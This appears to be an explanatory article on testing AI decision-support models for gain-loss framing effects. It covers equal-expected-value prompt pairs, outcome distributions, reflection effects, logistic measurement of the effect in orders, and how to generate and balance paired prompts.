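# Testing AI decision support for framing effects: paired prompts with equal expected values

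## What a framing test measures

A framing effect is a change in a choice caused by wording the same facts differently. Psychologists have measured such effects in people since the early 1980s. Researchers now run the same kind of experiment on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and many tools that help people with medical, financial and legal decisions. A tester writes two versions of one decision problem, one about what people stand to keep or save and one about what they stand to lose, and compares the answers.

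### The disease problem

The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another read descriptions in terms of deaths.

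| Version | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain wording (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Loss wording (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

Both rows describe the same two programmes. If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die, and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. Still, most students who read about lives saved chose the certain programme, and most who read about deaths chose the risky one.

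The *sure option* is the programme with the certain result, and the *gamble* is the one whose result depends on chance. A *frame* is one of several wordings of the same options and outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean the chooser's conception of the options and their possible outcomes, which they thought depended on habits and norms as well as on the text. A tester controls only the text, so in testing it is more practical to use "frame" for the wording. A *scenario* is the decision problem with its facts and numbers, apart from any particular wording, and a *pair* is the gain-worded and loss-worded versions of one scenario.

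An option's *expected value* is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The sure option's expected number of survivors is 1 × 200 = 200, and the gamble's is (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200. Both have an expected 400 deaths. An option's *outcome distribution* is the full list of its final outcomes with their probabilities. The sure option has one possible outcome, 200 alive and 400 dead. The gamble has two, everyone alive with probability 1/3 and everyone dead with probability 2/3. The two programmes therefore have the same expected value but different outcome distributions, which is why only the gamble is risky. Rewording a programme should change neither its expected value nor its outcome distribution.

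The usual summary of the result is the *framing gap*, the share choosing the sure option under gain wording minus the share choosing it under loss wording. Here it is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. Each student saw only one version, so the gap compares two groups and can't be used to identify which students would have switched. A tester can give the same language model both versions in separate conversations, and so can compare its answers within each pair as well as the overall shares.

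### Description invariance

Either option can be a reasonable choice. Someone who dislikes risk may reasonably prefer 200 certain survivors to a one-in-three chance of 600, even though the expected values match. This preference is consistent with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In that theory, a person assigns some utility to each final outcome, and 600 survivors need not be worth three times as much as 200. But the two majorities in the table, taken together, are inconsistent with the theory. If utility depends on who is alive at the end, anyone who prefers the sure option in the first row should also prefer it in the second.

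The principle being tested is description invariance. Five years after the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman wrote in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They ranked this principle and the other main assumptions of expected utility theory by how hard each is to reject. Many theorists had given up cancellation, the rule that a chooser should ignore any circumstance in which all options turn out the same. Some had given up transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but according to the paper, nobody had given up invariance.

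A tester who relies on invariance doesn't need an answer key or a view about how much risk an adviser should recommend. Different answers to two equivalent descriptions are enough to show a framing effect.

A framing test can also use options that are not equally good. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. In the statistics used, 10 of 100 surgery patients died during or soon after the operation and 34 were alive after five years. Of 100 radiation patients, none died during treatment and 22 were alive after five years. The share of respondents who favoured radiation rose from 18% when the figures counted survivors to 44% when they counted deaths. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible than patients. Reasonable people could choose either treatment, but the same statistics produced different preferences.

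Tversky and Kahneman also describe two ways a chooser could satisfy invariance. One is to translate every description into a standard form before judging it, for instance by always counting survivors. The other is to rank options by expected value, since the ranking is the same whether one counts survivors or deaths. When the expected values are equal, the second kind of chooser is indifferent, so if the question demands an answer, something other than expected value has to decide it. The wording could decide it without changing the expected number of deaths. The disease problem is therefore a sensitive test of consistency but a poor measure of how much harm an inconsistency does.

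### Why people's choices shift

Tversky and Kahneman explained their result with prospect theory, their 1979 description of how people choose under risk. On this account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit matters a little less than the one before. The word "saved" tends to make readers start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while "die" tends to make them start from no deaths and count losses. A certain gain of 200 then feels better than a one-third chance of 600, so people avoid the risk, while a certain loss of 400 feels worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600, so people seek it. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives the value curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, which raises each amount to the power 0.88. Leaving aside the theory's separate adjustment of probabilities,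 the sure gain scores about 106 and the gamble about 93. For losses, where a higher score is worse, the sure option scores about 195 and the gamble about 186. Prospect theory also holds that losses hurt roughly twice as much as equal gains please, which it calls loss aversion, but doubling both loss scores leaves their order unchanged, so the switch in preference here comes from the bend in the curve rather than from loss aversion.

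A framing test does not depend on this explanation. Kühberger describes several alternatives, some based on emotion and others on what readers infer from the choice of words, but none has become the accepted account. A tester can check whether a language model's answers change with the framing without assuming that the model has a reference point.

Fifty points is also a large gap by later standards. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies built like the disease problem, in which 63% of people chose the sure option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording, a gap of 22 points. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,697 American adults in which the gap was 23.7 points with the standard wording and smaller when both options were fully spelled out. That difference bears on a long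 dispute over whether the original descriptions are equivalent. A gap in the low twenties is therefore a fairer human benchmark for a model than 50 points.

DeKay's figures also differ from the 1981 result because a majority avoided the risk under both wordings, with about 76% of participants taking the sure option under gain wording and about 52% under loss wording. Kühberger describes the reverse case, an imaginary experiment in which most people gamble under both wordings. In it, 10 of 30 people choose the sure option under gain wording and 3 of 30 under loss wording. A test that requires the full pattern from prospect theory, caution with gains and risk-taking with losses, would find only half of it here, even though the share choosing the sure option differs by 23 percentage points between the two wordings.

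The comparison between wordings is the better standard for testing an adviser because it is the one that follows from invariance. A model that recommends the gamble every time under both wordings has a framing gap of zero, so this test will not show whether its advice is reckless.

### Three kinds of framing

Researchers have used the word "framing" for experiments that share little beyond having a positive and a negative version. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued that this was why the literature looked so mixed, and sorted the experiments into three kinds.

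In risky-choice framing, the kind used in the disease problem, the options differ in risk, and their wording affects how willing the chooser is to take the riskier one.

In attribute framing, the wording changes how people evaluate a single characteristic of something. For example, ground beef can be described as 80% lean or 20% fat. Peng, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, told some Chinese undergraduates that 70 of 100 patients got better on a drug, and told others that 30 of 100 did not. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 6 (very good), the first group gave the drug an average of 4.36 and the second gave it 3.26. The task involves no gamble, so prospect theory's account of risk-taking does not apply. Most researchers favour a simpler explanation, that a positive label calls up positive associations.

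In goal framing, a persuasive message either promises a benefit for doing something or warns of the harm in not doing it. Peng and colleagues had a doctor tell bacon lovers either that their cholesterol would fall if they stopped eating bacon or that it would rise if they continued. The warning worked slightly better. According to Kühberger, goal-framing effects across the literature are very small and mostly not significant, whereas the evidence for risky-choice framing is strong.

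Only risky-choice framing calls for a comparison of expected values, because it presents two options with stated payoffs and probabilities. The tester can calculate both expected values and set them equal. An attribute-framing item has one proportion and its complement, such as 70% and 30%, so the tester only checks that they add up to 100%. If the item also states what success and failure are worth, the tester can calculate an expected value, but there is no second option to compare it with. A goal-framing message usually has no probabilities, and one version describes what happens if a person acts while the other describes what happens if they don't.

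A claim that a model "shows framing effects" may rest on tests of only one kind of framing, which are weak evidence about other kinds. For example, a model might rate a drug more highly when told its 70% success rate than when told its 30% failure rate, yet give steady answers about gambles however they are worded, or the reverse.

### From choosing to advising

In one of the first such tests on a language model, Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, found that OpenAI's GPT-3 changed its preferences between gambles depending on whether the problem presented gains or losses. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, also found the effect in later models, with gaps of 27 to 79 points when the models saw only the scenario.

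Experiments of this sort put the model in the place of the student answering a questionnaire, where it reads two options and picks one. In decision support, the model instead advises someone else, who will make the decision and live with the result. That person has their own attitude to risk, which the model may or may not have information about, and reads the model's reasons as well as its recommendation. Framing can also change the advice without changing which option is recommended. A recommendation to operate may be worded more hesitantly, or spend longer on what could go wrong, and the patient may act differently as a result.

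An adviser can also decline to commit, which the 1981 questionnaire did not allow. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models about treatments, investments, careers and consumer disputes, and let them answer yes, no or uncertain. Rewording a chance of success as the matching chance of failure changed the answer in about a third of cases, almost always to or from "uncertain", and reversed a yes or no in fewer than one case in a hundred. A tester who counted only reversals would have called these models stable, and one who forced a yes or no would have missed the uncertain answers. The study is closer to attribute framing than to the disease problem, because each question concerns one proposed action and one probability rather than a choice between a sure option and a gamble. But a model asked to recommend one of two programmes may also say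 that it depends on the patient, and the tester needs a way to record that answer.

In a laboratory the experimenter picks the frame, but in ordinary use it depends on how the question is worded. One patient tells an AI adviser that 90% of people survive an operation, and another, with the same diagnosis and the same surgeon, tells it that 10% die. Neither is trying to steer the answer, and neither can tell if the other gets different advice. Often no person chooses the wording. A hospital system may fill in a mortality rate because its database has a field for mortality, or another AI model may summarise a long report and keep the losses but drop the gains.

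A user's wording sometimes reveals how they feel about a decision. A person who writes only about what they might lose may be afraid of losing it, and a good human adviser would take that into account. In a framing test, the tester deliberately rules out such differences between users as a cause of different advice by writing both versions and attributing them to the same person, with the same facts and stated aims.

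## What has to be equal: expected values and whole outcome distributions

Testers usually write a pair of prompts so that the sure option and the gamble have the same expected value within each prompt, and each option has the same outcome distribution in both prompts. Matching the distributions lets the tester attribute a changed answer to the wording, which equal expected values alone would not. Equal expected values make the choice close, so a small effect of wording is more likely to show.

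### A worked example

Suppose a supplier's failure threatens 900 of a company's orders, and the company asks an AI adviser to choose between two recovery plans. One plan saves 360 orders for certain. The other has a 40% chance of saving all 900 and otherwise saves none.

| Version | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | The company saves 360 orders | 40% chance that it saves all 900, 60% chance that it saves none |
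| Loss wording | The company loses 540 orders | 40% chance that it loses none, 60% chance that it loses all 900 |

To derive the loss wording, the tester subtracts each number of saved orders from 900 and leaves its probability unchanged. Saving 360 becomes losing 540, and a 40% chance of saving all 900 becomes a 40% chance of losing none. A tester can easily keep the 40% with the word "all" by mistake and write "a 40% chance of losing all 900". That gamble has an expected loss of 360 orders, not 540, which makes it much better than the sure option.

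The sure option's expected number of saved orders is 1 × 360 = 360, and the gamble's is (0.4 × 900) + (0.6 × 0) = 360. The expected number of lost orders is also equal, at 540 for the sure option and (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 900) = 540 for the gamble. For any total and any exact probability, multiplying the two gives the sure amount that matches the gamble. This does not work for a range such as 10% to 50%, because the gamble's expected value then depends on the probability the reader assumes.

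A risk-neutral adviser judges plans only by expected value, so it has no reason to prefer either plan. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fits several models of choice to language models' decisions about gambles, and the risk-neutral one predicts a 50% chance of each answer whenever the expected values are equal. The same influence changes an answer's probability most when that probability starts near 50%. In a logistic model, the usual statistical model for two-way choices, an influence that lowers the sure option's share from 50% to 23% would lower a 95% share only to 85%.

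Equal expected values don't guarantee that a model starts near 50%. When given only the scenario, the six models tested by Chandramouli and Gernand chose the sure option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording, although the two options had equal or nearly equal expected values. A risk-averse adviser clearly favors the sure option even when expected values are equal.

A framing test can also work without this match. The lung cancer question and the questions Zhang and colleagues asked both lacked it, but the comparisons are still valid because the two versions of each question gave the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

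### Why equal expected values are not enough

Suppose the tester keeps the gain-worded prompt but puts a different gamble into the loss-worded one, with an 80% chance of saving 450 orders and a 20% chance of saving none. Worded as losses, the gamble is an 80% chance of losing 450 orders and a 20% chance of losing all 900. The expected number saved is 0.8 × 450 = 360, and the expected loss is (0.8 × 450) + (0.2 × 900) = 540, so every expected value in the pair still matches.

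The two gambles carry very different risks. In the replacement, the chance of losing every order falls from 60% to 20%, the best possible result falls from 900 saved orders to 450, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results spread, falls from 441 orders to 180. A company that would go bankrupt without any orders might sensibly refuse any plan with more than a one-in-four chance of losing them all. Under that rule, it would reject the original gamble but could accept the replacement. An adviser that recommended the sure option in one prompt and the gamble in the other could be applying the same rule to two different problems, and the tester would wrongly record a framing effect.

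The problem remains even if the adviser has no such cut-off. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky call a person risk averse if that person prefers a certain amount to any gamble with the same expected value. A risk-averse adviser therefore prefers saving 360 orders for certain to either gamble, but by different margins. Suppose its utility is the square root of the number of orders saved. The original gamble then has an expected utility of 0.4 × √900 = 12, so the adviser values it the same as saving 144 orders for certain. The replacement has an expected utility of 0.8 × √450, or about 17, which is the utility of saving 288 orders for certain. Economists call these certain amounts the gambles' certainty equivalents. A language model's answers often vary from one repeat to the next, so a narrower margin can lower the share of answers that choose the certain option even if the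 wording has no effect.

Two options with the same outcome distribution have the same expected value, spread and chance of disaster, and the same certainty equivalent for any given utility function. For each option in both prompts, the tester should therefore list every final outcome as orders saved and orders lost, with its probability, and compare the lists line by line.

### Framing and reflection

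Some experiments described as tests of framing change the payoffs themselves from gains to losses. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems include both this kind of change and a change in the description alone. The amounts are in Israeli pounds, and a typical family's net income at the time was about 3,000 pounds a month.

| Problem | Result of the sure option | Result of the gamble | Chose the sure option |
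|---|---|---|---|
| 3: gains | 3,000 richer | 80% chance of 4,000 richer, otherwise no change | 80% |
| 3′: losses | 3,000 poorer | 80% chance of 4,000 poorer, otherwise no change | 8% |
| 11: a bonus of 1,000, then gains | 1,500 richer | 50% chance of 2,000 richer, 50% chance of 1,000 richer | 84% |
| 12: a bonus of 2,000, then losses | 1,500 richer | 50% chance of 2,000 richer, 50% chance of 1,000 richer | 31% |

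Kahneman and Tversky called the switch between Problems 3 and 3′ the reflection effect. Most respondents avoided risk when they stood to gain and took it when they stood to lose. The 72-point difference is not a framing gap, because being 3,000 richer is a different situation from being 3,000 poorer, and someone can treat risk differently in the two without contradicting themselves.

In Problem 11, respondents received 1,000 and chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. In Problem 12, they received 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. As Kahneman and Tversky point out, Problem 12 is Problem 11 with 1,000 added to the bonus and 1,000 subtracted from every later outcome. The final amounts are identical, so the difference of 84 − 31 = 53 points counts as a framing gap. They attribute the gap to respondents ignoring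 the bonus because both options included it.

A tester could easily write a reflection pair about orders by mistake. One prompt might describe a choice between 360 new orders for certain and a 40% chance of 900 new orders, and the other a choice between a certain loss of 360 existing orders and a 40% chance of losing 900. The numbers match, but the sure option leaves the company 360 orders up in one prompt and 360 down in the other. Adding a bonus, as in Problems 11 and 12, can make the final results equal. Even then, the company gains orders in one prompt and loses them in the other, and a person may care about having had something taken away. The 900-order pair avoids this because the company starts with the same threatened orders under both wordings.

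### Payne's gain and loss scenarios

A study of recent language models shows how much depends on this distinction. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models seven scenarios about business, careers, sport and international conflict, each in a gain and a loss version, with 25 repeats per model and version. There were three options: 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point, and a 25% chance of 2 points. Each is worth 0.5 points on average, and Payne argues that this isolates the effect of framing. (The paper gives the riskiest option a variance of 0.375, but its payoffs imply 0.75. The expected values are correct.)

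The largest effect came from a scenario about the last two minutes of a championship game. In the gain version, the score is level and the options gain points. In the loss version, the team trails by 15 and the options prevent the opponents from extending their lead. The models chose the riskiest play in 1 of 125 runs when the score was level and in 107 of 125 when the team was behind.

These versions describe different games. When the score is level, a guaranteed half-point lead wins the title if nothing else happens, while the riskier plays take the lead only 50% or 25% of the time, so a coach who cares about winning should choose the guaranteed lead. When the team is 15 points behind, none of the options closes the gap on the stated numbers, so playing safe has little benefit. A coach could sensibly make the same switch as the models.

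Changed facts may also explain a result that Payne found puzzling. In the career scenario, the models chose a guaranteed job in 87% of loss-version runs and 42% of gain-version runs, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. The loss version describes an industry with widespread layoffs, while the gain version describes emerging fields with room to grow, so a guaranteed job is worth more in the loss version.

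The territorial disputes come closer to a framing test, because both versions begin from the same crisis and count the same points of territorial control. In the border dispute, the models chose to negotiate in 25% of runs in the loss version and 68% in the gain version. But the loss version says the occupied land rightfully belongs to the model's country and warns that inaction could mean losing it permanently, while the gain version calls the land disputed and presents the crisis as an opportunity. A leader could reasonably take more risk to recover territory than to acquire it.

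Payne also gave two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, the problem in mathematical symbols. Their answers rated the options as equal in 396 of 400 runs, and when they had to pick one, they took the certain option in all 399 valid runs. Payne concludes that the framing effect depends on the language of the scenarios. However, the symbolic prompts also defined the value of a change as its size and asked for the action with the highest expected value. These instructions required risk neutrality, so a correct calculation had to end in a tie. The final positions still differed, because the loss versions started below the reference point and the gain versions started at it. The forced choices also show that indifference does not always produce a 50:50 split, because a model that calculates a tie may break it the same way every time.

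The options within each of Payne's prompts therefore have equal expected values, but the outcomes differ between prompts. The results are good evidence that these models take different risks in different circumstances, but weak evidence that they violate description invariance. Payne found no systematic difference between models that reason at length before answering and those that don't, whereas Ge and colleagues' 2026 comparison of 20 models, summarised by Chandramouli and Gernand, found framing effects only in the conversational ones. One reason for this could be that even a model that reasons carefully has no cause to ignore a 15-point deficit in Payne's scenarios.

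Payne's loss version of the championship scenario does not state how many points the opponents would otherwise score, so a reader cannot convert the points prevented into a final score. The two versions could become a proper pair if both kept the same score and stated that number. Suppose the team trails by 15 and the opponents will score 2 more points unless a play stops them. For the safest option, "prevents 0.5 of the 2 points" then means the same as "concedes 1.5 points". The middle option has an even chance of conceding 1 point or 2, and the riskiest has a 25% chance of conceding none and a 75% chance of conceding 2. All three concede 1.5 points on average, and the final score no longer depends on the wording.

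### Prompts with unequal expected values

A model can give the same answer under both wordings without weighing the options. It might always choose the certain option or the first one listed. Prompts in which one option is clearly better can expose such patterns.

Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, used this check on people, in a task taken from an earlier brain-imaging experiment. Participants received an amount such as €50 and chose between a sure option and a gamble. The sure option was described as keeping €10 in one frame and losing €40 in the other, while the gamble offered a 20% chance of keeping the full €50. The two options had equal expected values in 64 trials. Another 32 were catch trials, where the sure option was half the starting amount and the gamble had either a 95% or a 5% chance of keeping everything. With €50,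 participants chose between a certain €25 and a gamble worth €47.50 or €2.50 on average. Talmi and colleagues excluded six control participants who preferred the worse option.

For the 900 orders, the equivalent test compares saving 450 for certain with a 95% chance of saving all 900, and then with a 5% chance. An extremely cautious adviser could still defend choosing the certain 450 over the 95% chance. If utility is the number of orders saved raised to a fixed power, that choice requires a power below about 0.07, compared with 0.5 for the square root. A stricter check uses options that no attitude to risk can justify. Nobody who wants to save orders should prefer a 40% chance of saving 300 to saving 360 for certain. Nor should they prefer the certain 360 to a gamble with a 40% chance of saving 900 and a 60% chance of saving 400.

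The tester should present these checks in both wordings and leave them out when calculating the main framing gap. An experimenter can exclude a person who fails the checks, but should include an AI adviser's failures in the results, because its users would receive the same bad advice.

In *Working memory loads differentially influence frame-induced bias and normative choice*, Hinson, Whitney and colleagues (2019) made the expected values unequal in most trials so that they could score choices as right or wrong. The gain trials offered a sure gain of 5 or a gamble with a top prize of 80, and the loss trials offered a sure loss of 5 or a gamble with a top prize of 20. Three of the four gambles were worth more than the sure option in the gain trials, compared with one of the four in the loss trials. People usually gambled when the gamble was worth more and seldom when it was worth less, but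 they also gambled more in the loss trials, which suggests that a frame can shift choices even when one option is better. The design can measure accuracy, but the gain and loss trials offered different outcomes, so comparing them mixes framing with reflection.

### Measuring the effect in orders

Testers can also use unequal expected values to measure how strong a framing effect is. The tester keeps the gamble the same and varies the number of orders that the sure option saves, using 270, 315, 360, 405 and 450. The matching loss-worded prompts state losses of 630, 585, 540, 495 and 450, so one scenario gives ten prompts. Four of the five amounts deliberately make the sure option's expected value differ from the gamble's, but each gain-worded prompt still has a loss-worded partner with the same outcome distributions.

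The tester then fits a logistic regression to the answers:

logit P(sure) = a + b(S − 360) + cL

P(sure) is the probability that the model recommends the sure option, and its logit is the natural logarithm of P(sure) divided by 1 − P(sure). S is the number of orders the sure option saves, and L is 1 for loss wording and 0 for gain wording. The constant a is the model's preference when the sure option saves 360 orders under gain wording, b is the effect of saving one more order, and c is the effect of loss wording.

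Suppose b = 0.02 and c = −1.2. Loss wording lowers the logit by 1.2, and each extra saved order raises it by 0.02, so the sure option has to save 1.2 / 0.02 = 60 more orders to be recommended as often as before. In general the figure is −c/b. Setting a = 0.6 for illustration, the equation predicts these shares:

| Orders saved by the sure option | 270 | 315 | 360 | 405 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
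| Recommends it, gain wording | 23% | 43% | 65% | 82% | 92% |
| Recommends it, loss wording | 8% | 18% | 35% | 57% | 77% |
| Framing gap, before rounding the shares | 15 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 15 |

The framing gap is nearly twice as large in the middle of the table as at the ends, although the wording is worth 60 orders throughout. Two models could therefore show different gaps at 360 orders just because one is more cautious overall. Varying the sure amount also helps with a model that always takes the certain 360. When the sure option saves only 270, that model may start to gamble and show an effect of wording.

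Researchers have measured attitudes to risk this way before. *Sensitivity and Bias in Decision-Making under Risk* reports that people choosing between a likelier gain and a larger one split evenly only when the larger, riskier gain had 38% more expected value. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) derives each gamble's certainty equivalent from the point where the language model is indifferent between the gamble and a certain payoff. It fits its model of choice separately for each framing condition. In the order example, the adviser is indifferent at 330 certain orders under gain wording and at 390 under loss wording, so the certainty equivalents are 60 orders apart.

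The calculation assumes that an extra saved order has the same effect under both wordings. The tester can check this by adding the term (S − 360) × L. If its coefficient is large, the effect of the wording depends on the sure amount, and a single figure is misleading. If b is close to zero, the model is barely responding to the number of orders, and dividing by b gives a huge, meaningless figure. The result also does not measure loss aversion, which requires gambles that mix a possible gain with a possible loss, as *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* explains.

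Measuring the difference in orders gives a better idea of the possible harm than a framing gap does. When the sure option saves 340 orders, this adviser leans towards it under gain wording, although the gamble saves 20 more on average. When the sure option saves 380, the adviser leans towards the gamble under loss wording, although the gamble saves 20 fewer on average. A mildly risk-averse company might be happy with the advice at 340 orders, because it gives up a little on average to avoid a large risk. At 380, the same company would save fewer orders on average and take on more risk.

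## Writing the paired prompts

A tester who has only one or two scenarios can write the gain-worded prompt by hand and edit it into the loss-worded one. Across a hundred scenarios, hand editing tends to introduce small differences in tone or fact unrelated to the frame, so it is safer to record the facts of each scenario once and have a program produce both wordings from that record.

### From a record to two prompts

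The record for the 900-order scenario might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which of two recovery plans the company should carry out |
| Facts | A supplier has failed. If the company does nothing, customers will cancel all the affected orders. The plans cost the same |
| Stakes | 900 orders |
| Payoffs | Sure option: 360 orders delivered. Gamble: 900 delivered or none |
| Probabilities | Gamble: 40% for 900, 60% for none |

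The introduction shared by both prompts states the facts without the words "save" or "lose", because either word would put the same frame into both.

Zhang and colleagues kept a similar record for each scenario, including the action being considered, its possible benefit and downside, and why the decision matters. GPT-5 proposed 288 scenarios, and the researchers selected and refined 240 of them. They generated the gain and loss sentences from fixed templates rather than with GPT-5. A language model can easily supply varied situations, but it may change the tone when it rewords a sentence.

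Next, the program computes the loss figures from the record, such as 540 lost orders for the sure option. It should store probabilities as exact fractions. Chandramouli and Gernand described a chance in their prompts as "1-in-3 (about 33%)", and a program that used the rounded figure would set the matching sure amount at 198 out of 600 instead of 200. The program should also reject any record with an empty field or with probabilities that don't add up to 1.

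Finally, the program fills a fixed template for each option, changing only the verb and the amounts. The gain-worded prompt is:

> One of our suppliers has failed, and this affects 900 customer orders. If we do nothing, the customers will cancel all of them. We have two recovery plans, which cost the same, and we can carry out only one.
>
> Plan A: We save exactly 360 of the 900 orders.
>
> Plan B: There is a 40% chance that we save all 900 orders and a 60% chance that we save none.
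>
> Which plan do you recommend? Answer "Plan A", "Plan B" or "no recommendation".

The loss-worded prompt is:

> One of our suppliers has failed, and this affects 900 customer orders. If we do nothing, the customers will cancel all of them. We have two recovery plans, which cost the same, and we can carry out only one.
>
> Plan A: We lose exactly 540 of the 900 orders.
>
> Plan B: There is a 40% chance that we lose none of the orders and a 60% chance that we lose all 900 orders.
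>
> Which plan do you recommend? Answer "Plan A", "Plan B" or "no recommendation".

The word "exactly" stops a reader from taking 360 as a minimum. Both prompts list the gamble's better outcome first, so the order of the outcomes doesn't change with the frame.

Templates make large tests possible. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a framework that tests for cognitive biases by pairing a control template with a treatment template and filling both from a list of scenarios. The framework produced 30,000 test cases. But any odd phrasing in a template affects every result. Zhang and colleagues therefore also rewrote 40 of their scenarios by hand in a conversational style, leaving one gap in each for the gain or loss sentence, so the two versions of each scenario still differed only in that sentence.

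### Option order and separate conversations

In both prompts above, the sure option comes first and is labelled A. A model that favours the first option or the letter A would choose it for reasons unrelated to risk. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that the order of two gambles strongly influenced the choices of conversational models but hardly affected those of reasoning models. The direction of the bias can also depend on how the question is asked. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found order effects mostly in GPT-5-mini, which leaned 15.8 points towards the first-listed option when it restated its view freely and 23.3 points towards the last-listed option in yes/no questions.

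The tester should therefore make a second copy of each prompt in which the gamble comes first, as Plan A. If the model favours whichever option comes first, the sure option's share will rise in one copy and fall in the other, so the bias largely cancels out in the average. This doubles the number of calls. *GYROval* (2026) reports that telling a model the options are in random order does not remove the bias, so there is no obvious way to avoid the extra calls.

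This swap moves the letter and the position together, so it can't show which of them the model is responding to. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same limit in its test, which moved the correct answer between four lettered positions. Separating the effects of letter and position would take two more copies, with Plan B printed above Plan A. A framing test rarely needs the extra copies, because the simple swap balances both biases.

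Chandramouli and Gernand instead chose the sure option's position at random on every run. That is easier to program, but 30 random draws rarely split evenly. Suppose that coming first adds 20 points to the sure option's share, and that it comes first in 20 of 30 gain-worded runs and 10 of 30 loss-worded runs. Order alone would then produce a framing gap of 20 × (20/30 − 10/30), or about 7 points. Assigning 15 runs of each wording to each order avoids this. With either method, the program should record each answer as "sure option" or "gamble", because the same letter can refer to different options in different copies.

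The tester then gives the model each prompt in a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off. In a shared conversation, a model that had just recommended the plan that saves 360 orders might treat the loss-worded prompt as the same problem and repeat its answer. The tester would then record no framing effect, although two users who each asked once, with different wordings, might still get different advice.

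### Mirrored scenarios

If every scenario in a set has only one wording, the tester can't separate the effect of the frame from that of the topic. Chandramouli and Gernand began with four scenarios of this kind. An outbreak and a threatened reserve fund had gain wording, and a storm and a wildfire had loss wording. A model could ignore wording but choose the sure option 90% of the time for the outbreak and the fund and 60% of the time for the storm and the wildfire. It would still have a framing gap of 30 points on these scenarios.

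They solved the problem by adding a mirrored version of each original scenario, with the same facts in the opposite frame. All four topics then appear under both wordings, and the imaginary model chooses the sure option 75% of the time under each, so its gap is zero. Testers who produce both wordings from every record get this balance automatically, but they have to add it when the scenarios come from older studies that used one wording each.

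The mirrored scenarios changed the results for two of the real models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. When these models could also read extra information about the options, their gaps on the original four scenarios were 0 to 2 points. On the mirrored four, the gaps were 7 to 22 points for GPT-4.1 and 10 to 29 for GPT-4o. Almost all of the difference came from the outbreak scenario worded in terms of deaths, which was not in the original set.

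Mirroring doubles the size of a prompt set that began with one wording per topic, and it can produce imperfect matches. Chandramouli and Gernand point out that their original outbreak scenario gives only the number of people saved, while the mirrored one includes the statement that 400 will die, so readers may not take them as exact complements. Orders and hectares are easier to mirror than lives because "lost" is a plain opposite of "saved" and adds no new image.

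### Several probabilities and stakes

A framing effect measured at one probability may not hold at another. Zhang and colleagues tested every scenario at four probabilities of success, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and had the models rate the risk of the proposed action from 1 to 5. Loss wording raised the average rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. It raised the models' stated confidence by 0.79 points at 20% and lowered it by 0.14 at 80%.

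The size of the printed number may be part of the reason. When the chance of success is 20%, the gain-worded prompt contains 20 and the loss-worded one contains 80, so a model that reacts to large percentages would appear to react to the frame. Placing the four levels evenly around 50% balances this out, because each wording then prints 20, 40, 60 and 80 once. The order example has the same problem, with 360 in one prompt and 540 in the other. Adding a second version with a 60% chance of saving everything fixes it, since the sure option then saves 540 orders and loses 360.

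The tester can also vary the stakes, either by using 90, 900 and 9,000 orders with the same probabilities or by keeping 900 orders and changing how much they matter to the company. Four probabilities, three stakes, two wordings and two option orders make 48 prompts from a single scenario. To use fewer prompts, the tester can give each scenario one level of stakes and spread the levels across the set of scenarios. The framing gap remains valid because both prompts in a pair share the same stakes, but the tester can no longer tell whether a larger gap in some scenarios comes from the stakes or the topic.

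### Neutral wording and both outcomes

Many testers would like a neutral prompt to compare the two frames with. Zhang and colleagues included one that gave "the estimated probability of a positive outcome", for example 60%. Their gain-worded prompt gave a 60% chance that the action would lead to a positive outcome. Both prompts describe the same outcome with the same number, so the "neutral" prompt is close to a second gain wording. If answers to it matched the gain-worded answers and differed from the loss-worded ones, a tester might wrongly conclude that only loss wording distorts advice. Zhang and colleagues therefore treated comparisons with their neutral prompt as secondary.

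Leaving out loaded words doesn't guarantee an unbiased baseline either. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) asked six models to compare two quantities in simple arithmetic problems, and found that answers shifted towards whichever of the words "more", "less" or "equal" appeared in the prompt. Without these words, most models still erred most often towards "more". When "more" was wrong, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose it 26% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B 93% of the time.

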